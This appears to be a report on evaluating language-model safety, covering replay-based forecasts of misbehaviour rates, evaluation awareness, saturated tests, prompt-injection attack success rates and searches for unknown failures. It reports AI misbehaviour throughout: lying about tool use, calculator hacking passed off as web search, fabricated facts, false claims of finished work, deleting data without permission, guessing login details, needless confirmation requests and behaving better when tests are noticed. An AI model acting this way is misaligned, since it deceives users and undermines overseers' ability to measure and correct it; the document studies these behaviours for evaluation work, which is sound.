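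Let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that the old and new models fail on a prompt. The new model's expected failure rate on a set of the old model's failures is $E[pq]/E[p]$, which depends on how similar the two models are. Its expected failure rate on a random sample is $E[q]$, the rate users will see if they keep sending the same kinds of messages.

However, a random sample has to be very large. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a simulation of 200,000 replies will contain about 20 bad ones. An increase to 30 could easily be due to chance.

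Williams and colleagues studied the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were harmful content or unsafe replies to vulnerable users, and most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how often it actually showed each behaviour, and simulated forecasts for the earlier releases in retrospect.

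### Real rates across four models

For nine of the content categories, Williams and colleagues could compare real use with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The table shows five of these categories. The rates for real use are flagged replies per 100,000, and the Challenging Prompts figures are the share of replies that broke the rules.

| Category | Measured on | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
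|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Real use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Help with violent crime | Real use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Help with non-violent crime | Real use | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 11.4% | 16.3% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| Sexual content | Real use | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
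| | Challenging Prompts | 5.4% | 6.6% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Extremism | Real use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Real error rates rose and fell from one version to the next, with no general improvement. For violent crime, Challenging Prompts got the direction of change wrong at every update. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the old set, but its real error rate was only slightly lower than GPT-5.2's.

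For hate, failure rates on Challenging Prompts moved in the same direction as in real use at each update, but in the opposite direction over the whole period. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the failure rate halved on Challenging Prompts but more than tripled in real use. For harassment, it fell slightly on Challenging Prompts (24.1% to 21.0%) but about doubled in real use (32.0 to 63.4). The selection effect could produce this pattern, because GPT-5 is closest to the 2025 models whose failures went into the set. But users may also have started sending more messages that invite hateful or harassing replies.

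### Predicting the direction of change

Nine categories and three updates give 27 changes to predict. Williams and colleagues checked whether each method correctly predicted a rise or a fall. For the simulation, they compared the new model's simulated rate with the old model's.

| Size of the real change | Number of cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
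| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation's advantage comes entirely from the large changes. On the small ones, neither method did much better than tossing a coin.

Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism. No model failed on the old extremism set, so the set could not show which model was worse, and Challenging Prompts predicted no change at each update. The actual failure rate changed by factors of about 18, 2.5 and 5.6.

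The simulation got all three of these directions right, but probably with some luck. Its extremism rates were about 1 or 2 in 100,000, and its samples seem to have contained 200,000 to 300,000 replies, so each rate depends on only a few flagged replies. Excluding extremism, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 9 of 10 large changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7. Both wrongly predicted a fall in sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

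Challenging Prompts' score of 7 out of 13 may still be too high. In April 2026, OpenAI published new results for GPT-5.2, with failure rates of 7.3% for hate and 5.2% for sexual content involving minors, up from 2.1% and 0.9% in the earlier results. With the new results, Challenging Prompts would have predicted that both rates would fall in GPT-5.4, but both rose, so its score would drop to 5 out of 13. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so an update to GPT-5.2 may explain the higher failure rates.

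### Predicting the rates themselves

A simulation also predicts the rate of each kind of misbehaviour. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were far larger. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a forecast that nothing would change could also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times as common as others.

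The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best test, because Williams and colleagues made them without knowing the outcome. All rates in this table are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
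| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly. But it missed a rise of similar size in emotional reliance, and it forecast less than half the real rate of fabricated facts.

Williams and colleagues converted Challenging Prompts scores into estimated rates by fitting a line for each category to the results of the three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were better than these estimates in six of nine categories. For non-violent crime, the perfect score on Challenging Prompts gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation forecast 12.0 and the real rate was 11.4.

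The statistical evidence for this advantage is weaker than the registered forecasts might suggest. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. These forecasts did not beat Challenging Prompts by a significant margin ($p = 0.13$). After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which did much better ($p = 0.006$). After seeing the outcomes, they corrected a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates look worse than they were. The final p-value is 0.047, which they say should not count as confirmation.

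They also compared the simulation with the simplest possible forecast, that every rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2. They had expected the simulation to do better, but overall it did not ($p = 0.66$). They scored each forecast by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K \log f + (N-K)\log(1-f)\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the forecast rate and $K$ is the number of flagged replies among $N$ real ones. A lower score is better. Errors on common behaviours usually affect the total most, so three categories largely decided the result. The simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It correctly predicted the rise in lies about tools, and this gain was almost as large as its loss on fabricated facts.

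Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 categories. Where the change was smaller, it was closer in only 3 of 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which matters most when the true rate barely moves. Developers cannot know before release which rates will change, so they can only tell afterwards where the simulation had this advantage. However, a forecast of no change can never warn them that a rate will rise.

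Some of the bias cancels out if the developer compares two simulations. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6, well below its real rate of 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which looks like a large improvement over the real GPT-5.2 rate but almost no change from the simulated one. The real rate rose by 13% between the two models.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model did a sum in its browser tool and presented it as a web search, so a user could get a correct sum and still wrongly believe that the model had looked something up. OpenAI classes this behavior as reward hacking.

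No collection of earlier failures would have contained this behaviour. But it appeared when Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reply to conversations from GPT-5's time, and they concluded that their automated audit would have found it before release. The old conversations only needed to contain the kinds of request that could trigger the behaviour in the new model.

This is one retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour that people already knew about, so it gives little idea of how often the audit would miss something rarer or harder to recognise. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If a new kind occurred in 1 reply out of 35,000, the sample would contain about 20 examples, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be 0.5%. The audit therefore makes new misbehaviour above that rate unlikely, but only if it always detects a behaviour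 that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed this and did not test it.

A test of a related system suggests that unfamiliar behaviour is harder to catch. OpenAI uses a monitor to rate model misbehaviour in its staff's coding sessions from 0 to 4. For the GPT-5.5 release, OpenAI took cases at level 3 and removed the description of that kind of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor rated 95% of the cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. At the time, staff mainly reviewed cases at levels 3 and 4, so they might have missed many serious cases of an unfamiliar kind.

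The rate of a known behaviour can still be hard to predict. The forecast for GPT-5.4 suggested that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but the actual rate was three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast. This was the simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic set-up

A forecast can be wrong because users have started sending different messages, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own time in use. Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be GPT-5.4's simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's time, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ its simulated rate on conversations from its own time, and $r(5.4)$ its real rate. Then

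$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right comes from using older conversations, and the second from differences between the simulation and the product. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the simulation and the product must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking error.

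Conversations with one version of the model were a fairly good substitute for conversations with the next, even though the models' failures had changed a lot. This is encouraging for reusing old data. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that the simulation did not generate replies through the same software as ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

Fresh conversations may work better still. While a single model was in use, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during this time, so not all of this variation came from users.

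Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding session can include hundreds of actions that depend on files and online services, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to online services.

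They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model saw a session's real ending alongside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool-playing model had none of these aids, and 49.5% when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the endings apart would choose the simulated one 50% of the time.

### Whether the model notices

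A model shows *evaluation awareness* when it recognizes that it is being tested or reasons about whether it is. A model that behaves better when it notices a test will look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in real use, in simulation, and on two groups of purpose-built alignment tests.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
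|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than either group of tests. GPT-5.2 often identified the purpose-built tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In real use, many of the conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

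The comparison did not include Challenging Prompts. Its conversations also come from real use, so the simulation may have little or no advantage over it here. The advantage is clearest over tests that people or models invent.

Newer models may show more awareness of being tested. In the simulated coding sessions, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mixture of models, so OpenAI puts more weight on how well a judge could tell real sessions from simulated ones. The judge mistook Astra's simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. This is further than the earlier result from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but the judge was also a newer model and may have been better at the task.

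### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers cannot use OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

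GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on these conversations as in real use, although the conversations were at least a year and a half older than the model. This is strong evidence that old inputs can reveal new failures. A collection of the mistakes GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made in the same conversations would not have revealed calculator hacking.

Forecasts from WildChat conversations were less accurate than those from recent ones. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent data. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

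This method did much worse on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they probably calculated the two differently. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and few involve anything like a long task with tools.

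Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it either, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes conversations, the two rankings were almost identical. This could mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour or, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, that Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect ordinary faults. They add that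 GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, may favour OpenAI's models.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since included simulations in its system cards. In July 2026, it forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. It forecast a rise in sexual content, which Challenging Prompts did not show, and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health, from 0.03% to 0.02%. It also expected about 30% fewer false claims of completed work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. An audit of the simulated replies found no new kind of misbehaviour.

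OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. With around 20 categories, one or two of these changes could be due to chance. The simulation also showed no calculator hacking, but that result may not hold, because the GPT-5.4 forecast had also suggested that the behaviour was disappearing.

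To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 reply to its own past conversations and compared the resulting rates of disallowed content and misalignment with its real rates. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This check measures the quality of the set-up, but not whether users would behave differently with GPT-5.6 Sol.

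OpenAI could not fairly check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. In April it forecast that about 56 in 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the changed method. A forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps the graders and set-up fixed until the real results are in.

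One later forecast has some support from real outcomes. In simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed increases of a similar size. However, OpenAI gives no figures for the increase in real use, and some of the simulated sessions started from work with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's data.

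### Failures that replay misses

The clearest weakness of replaying old conversations is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one example. Tests that deliberately provoke a model are much better suited to finding such failures.

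Replayed conversations also don't cover new abilities, because people did not ask the old model to do things it couldn't do. The simulations leave out some existing uses too. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attached files, and OpenAI excluded conversations involving media other than text when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. Such a simulation could not have detected the decline that Ford and colleagues found in GPT-5's responses to prompts with pictures. Williams and colleagues also left out business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. People may discuss different things in these settings, so the forecasts may not apply there.

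People also change how they use a model after its release, as they did when they began asking ChatGPT for personal advice. Even last week's conversations cannot include the new uses people will try because the new model is better. A random sample of everyday coding work is also unlikely to include the unusual situations agents can end up in, such as the unsolved security tasks that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

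Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then adjust the estimated failure rates to account for the extra ones. That would make rare failures easier to measure without overstating how often they occur.

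## Keeping a test suite current

When a team keeps running the same tests, they find fewer bugs over time, because the team has already fixed the ones the tests can detect. In 1990 the software engineer Boris Beizer called this the *pesticide paradox*, by analogy with a farmer who sprays the same pesticide every year and is eventually left with the insects it doesn't kill.

With language models, new training can bring an old failure back, so a developer can't throw the old tests away, even though they reveal fewer and fewer new failures. A workable routine has four parts:

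1. Keep a fixed regression set, run it on every new model, and expect a nearly perfect score.
2. Keep another set that changes, with prompts that people or programs have recently aimed at the current model.
3. Search openly for failures that nobody has named, and write a test for each important one.
4. Stop relying on a test once its scores no longer help with a decision.

Anthropic's January 2026 guidance on testing agents describes a similar life cycle. It advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. A test of what an agent can do should begin with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement. Once agents pass it almost every time, the test can no longer show improvement, so developers can retire it to the regression set, where it can still detect a decline.

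The routine also depends on keeping the tests out of training. Anthropic says its alignment tests don't share tools, prompts or detailed scenario designs with its training, except where it notes otherwise. Many also cover behaviour that the training doesn't directly target.

### How tests stop being useful

The most common reason to replace a test set is saturation. By August 2025, OpenAI's models were close to perfect on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, and OpenAI said the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. The harder set that replaced it, Challenging Prompts (called Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's system cards), immediately showed differences between models. On this set, gpt-5-main was significantly better than GPT-4o at refusing to help with crime, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's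 researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations low severity.

A saturated test needs far more prompts to detect the same relative change. By the usual statistical standards, a developer needs about 200 prompts per model to detect a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, but about 4,700 to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests, one for connected services such as email and the other for search and function calls, because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI's newer tests use attacks from GPT-Red. But Astra has already reached 99.99% on the version with direct attacks, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6, so that replacement was useful for about one model generation.

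A perfect score on a safety test at least shows that the model resists the attacks in it. Saturation is a bigger problem in tests of dangerous abilities, where developers hope the model will fail. Anthropic used to rely on a suite of research tasks to rule out the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research, because a model that failed them almost certainly lacked the necessary skills. Claude Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. This doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the suite can no longer rule that out, so Anthropic now reports the results only for comparison and doesn't rely on them when it judges risk.

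Making a task harder can reveal differences between models that no longer show up on the original version. In one task, models had to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 made it 69.6 times faster on average and Opus 5 made it 68.5 times faster. Anthropic then wrote a harder version that starts from already optimised code. On that version, Mythos 5 made training 8.4 times faster and Opus 5 made it 14.2 times faster.

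A test can also stop being useful long before models reach its maximum score. OpenAI believes HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions, is approaching a *noise ceiling*, the point beyond which differences in score mostly reflect noise in the test. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' work, because gains on it have predicted gains on other tests much better than gains on HealthBench have.

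| Test, out of 100 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench, not adjusted for length | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench Professional, not adjusted for length | 57.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |

Long answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI takes 2.99 points off a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. Astra ranks first of the three models with this adjustment, but GPT-5.5 ranks first without it. The scoring rule affects this result more than the choice of model does. On HealthBench Professional, the models rank in the same order with or without the adjustment.

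Some tests have to be retired because their questions are faulty or have leaked into training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Its engineers had examined 138 problems that a model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, such as checks that reject correct solutions. Leading models could also reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. If the faulty problems, about 16% of the whole set, could be passed only with memorized answers, a model that scored above about 84% would probably be using some. Anthropic still listed the test for Opus 5 in July 2026 but had dropped it by September.

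Faulty items can also hide how good a model is. According to Anthropic's guidance on agents, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Among other faults, the grader rejected correct numbers because the model had rounded them. After Anthropic's researchers fixed the problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. Anthropic therefore advises developers to read transcripts, and to suspect the task when a strong model fails it on every one of many attempts.

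### When the result is inconclusive

Anthropic tests whether a model could run a deceptive influence campaign on social media largely by itself. It uses a version of the model with reduced safety training, because the released versions refuse. The model works in a simulation in which platforms ban accounts and limit activity. For Opus 5, Anthropic rebuilt the test with more realistic defences, larger operations and clearer scoring, and ran each scenario eight times at each level of difficulty instead of three. These are the median scores at the highest level, out of 32:

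| Model | Voter suppression | Political polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The rebuilt test first appeared in July 2026, and by September Mythos 5.1 scored near the maximum. That score is in the range Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, for models that can run such a campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. But Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The test no longer separates models near the threshold, and Claude simulates the people the campaign targets, so a high score doesn't show that real people would trust the model or change their minds.

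Both reasons are sound, but neither is evidence that the model falls below the threshold. If a developer counts an inconclusive result as a pass, a test that no longer gives clear results makes release easier. Anthropic is more cautious about one of its biological thresholds. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether its models can significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it treats them as if they can and applies the matching protections. A developer can decide before running a test whether to treat an inconclusive result as a pass or as a reason to apply the protections.

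### Changing a test without losing the comparison

When a developer improves a test, old scores can't be compared directly with new ones. Anthropic tests its coding agent with 61 malicious requests, running each one ten times. It updated the test between July and September 2026, and the same models got different scores. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | July | September |
|---|---|---|
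| Opus 5 | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 90.3% |

Anthropic put all the models through the updated test in September, and the new model scored 90.3%, nearly seven points ahead of Opus 5. Comparing that score with Opus 5's July score of 89.0% would have made the two models look almost equal. The test has so few prompts that a change in how it treats three or four of them could produce the whole shift in Opus 5's score. Anthropic's set of 112 malicious tasks on a simulated computer didn't change, and the older models have the same scores on it in both months.

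OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. It prints new scores for older models next to the new model's scores, but these come from the latest versions of the older models, which may differ from the launch versions. A useful record therefore gives the versions of the model, test and grader. OpenAI's change log for Astra includes some of this information. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, which a faulty configuration had affected, and added Astra's results on updated versions of several alignment tests so that readers could compare Astra with the new GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

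The grader needs particular care because it usually improves along with the models. Suppose two models each fail in 5% of conversations, and the old grader catches 60% of failures while the new one catches 90%. If the developer uses the old grader for the old model and the new grader for its successor, the measured failure rate rises from 3.0% to 4.5%, even though the true rate is the same. A developer who has stored the old model's answers can easily fix this by grading them with the new grader too. A new grader can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, so a developer should hide the model's identity from the grader.

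### Linking old scores to new ones

Sometimes a developer can't rerun the old model because its owner has retired it or withdrawn access. If the old and new tests share some prompts, the developer can still estimate how the old model would have done on the new test. Educational testing agencies use the same idea to compare students who took different versions of an exam.

Suppose the two versions of a test have 40 prompts in common:

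| | Whole old test | 40 shared prompts | Whole new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 85% | 32 passed (80%) | Not run |
| New model | Not run | 36 passed (90%) | 70% |

The overall scores suggest a fall from 85% to 70%. The shared prompts suggest that the new model is better and the new test is harder. To put both models on the new scale, the developer can work with odds, the number of passes divided by the number of failures. On the shared prompts, the odds are 32/8 for the old model and 36/4 for the new one. If the ratio between them is the same on the whole new test, the old model's odds there would be

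$$\frac{70}{30} \times \frac{32/8}{36/4} \approx 1.04$$

which is a score of about 51%. On the new scale, then, the models score 51% and 70%.

Forty prompts are too few for a firm answer, though. If we treat the two sets of results as independent and count only the chance variation on the shared prompts, the 95% range for the old model's score is about 22% to 79%. With 400 shared prompts and the same percentages, the range would be about 41% to 61%.

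The developer should pick the shared prompts at random from the old test and keep them secret. If the prompts come from the old model's failures, the selection effect will make the new model look better than it is. The same happens if they leak into the new model's training data.

Two recent results show why test suites need updating. Anthropic retired a prompt-injection test on which its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, and replaced it with attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that on a set of 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. By the time OpenAI tested Astra, the set had grown to 1,810 attacks, and the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

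Astra's 8.5% on the larger set is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0% on the smaller one. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both, and the odds of an attack succeeding against it were about 1.5 times as high on the larger set. The same factor would put Opus 5 at roughly 3% on that set. That is still lower than Astra's rate, but it is a rough estimate based on a single shared model. The test set-ups may also have differed, since Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those had.

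Anthropic does this kind of linking much more extensively for general ability. Its capability index combines scores from many tests into one number per model using *item response theory*, which estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty at the same time. Scores from models that were given several of the tests put those tests on a common scale. Anthropic fixes Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130 to anchor that scale. It recalculates the other values for each release, so older ones shift slightly.

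Opus 5 scored 162.1 on this index, based on 40 tests, and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, based on 67, but each score is uncertain by about four or five points. A safety index of this kind would be riskier to use, because a model could become both more honest and more willing to exceed its permissions without its overall score changing.

### Searching for failures nobody has named

Even a perfectly maintained test covers only known failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find others. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed this, looked for places where the user became more frustrated, anxious or upset, and judged whether ChatGPT had caused the change. A later step grouped the diagnoses into themes.

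Conversations that went downhill in this way were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to deliver work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, which the user discovered only after running it. A third problem was merely irritating, with ChatGPT ending eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue instead of continuing.

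It would be hard to write a test for any of these before someone had seen it. The macro, for example, looks acceptable until the user explains what it did. The search also found known differences between versions, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 following instructions better than GPT-5. This confirms that the search detects real differences, but doesn't show how many unknown failures it misses.

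It probably misses many, because most failures may not upset anyone. Suppose one conversation in ten goes downhill, and those are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation. They would then contain only

$$\frac{2 \times 10}{2 \times 10 + 90} \approx 18\%$$

of the conversations with violations. The search would be weakest on failures that users like, such as the flattery of April 2025, and on those they can't detect, such as calculator hacking, where the sum was often right. It also starts only after release, when the failure has already reached people.

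Sheahan found that stronger judges were better both at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at judging how serious those problems were. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1. A rise in discovered failures may therefore come from a better judge rather than from the model being tested. Using the new judge to reread a sample of old conversations would show how much of the rise comes from the judge.

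Developers can search for new failures before release by having one model probe another. Anthropic published a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools. The auditor can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's first trial tested 14 models on 111 situations. Some models tried to report their fictional employer for wrongdoing, even when what it had done was harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

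Bloom, a testing tool that Anthropic published in December 2025, starts from a researcher's description of a behaviour instead of a situation. It generates scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, runs them and measures how often it appears. Anthropic tried Bloom on models it had trained to have strange habits, and the tool distinguished them from an ordinary model for nine of the ten habits. Fresh scenarios are harder to train on than a fixed list, but a developer comparing two models should give both the same scenarios, or some of the difference in their results may come from the scenarios.

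Petri depends on someone thinking of the right kind of situation to test, and Bloom needs someone to name a behaviour first. Either could easily have found sycophancy in GPT-4o if someone had used it to test for that. Both also rely on a judge that may share the tested model's faults, and both can miss failures if the model recognises a test and behaves better.

Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had gaps of this kind, including impossible tasks, which were central to the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of its assessment. Mythos 5 identified blind spots that staff had discussed but the draft had not listed, including limited coverage of rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to describe well with any feasible number of test sessions, and that this is a general limit of behavioural testing.

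People sometimes find failures by reading transcripts, which is how Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos 5.1's training was rewarding guesses at login details. They then built a test from simulated computers without this fault and ran it on several models. Every model tried to guess login details in every run. A test that every model fails is no better for ranking them than one that every model passes, so for now the more useful figure is the share of runs with behaviour worse than guessing, which was about 20% for Mythos 5.1. The original measure will become useful again once training has reduced the guessing.

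### Relying on the predecessor's evidence

New tests are expensive, especially those that need experts or weeks of outside work. A developer may argue that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, and that the earlier evidence therefore covers both. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, sets conditions for this argument.

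The older model must qualify as a *safe reference model*. It must either have been on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, or have passed the full risk assessment, with the developer reporting the result to the EU's AI Office. The developer must also know enough about how the model works, which the Code assumes when the model is the developer's own. There must be no other good reason to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

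The new model is then *similarly safe or safer* if it meets three conditions:

- The developer can't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- Its scores on up-to-date, lightweight tests of the relevant abilities are all equal to or lower than the older model's, within a negligible margin. The developer may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
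- No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The developer has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the older model. It also has to make the case separately for each kind of risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

Qualifying saves the developer a good deal of work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code otherwise requires assessment by qualified independent evaluators, unless the developer can't find any after reasonable efforts. The developer of a qualifying model also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

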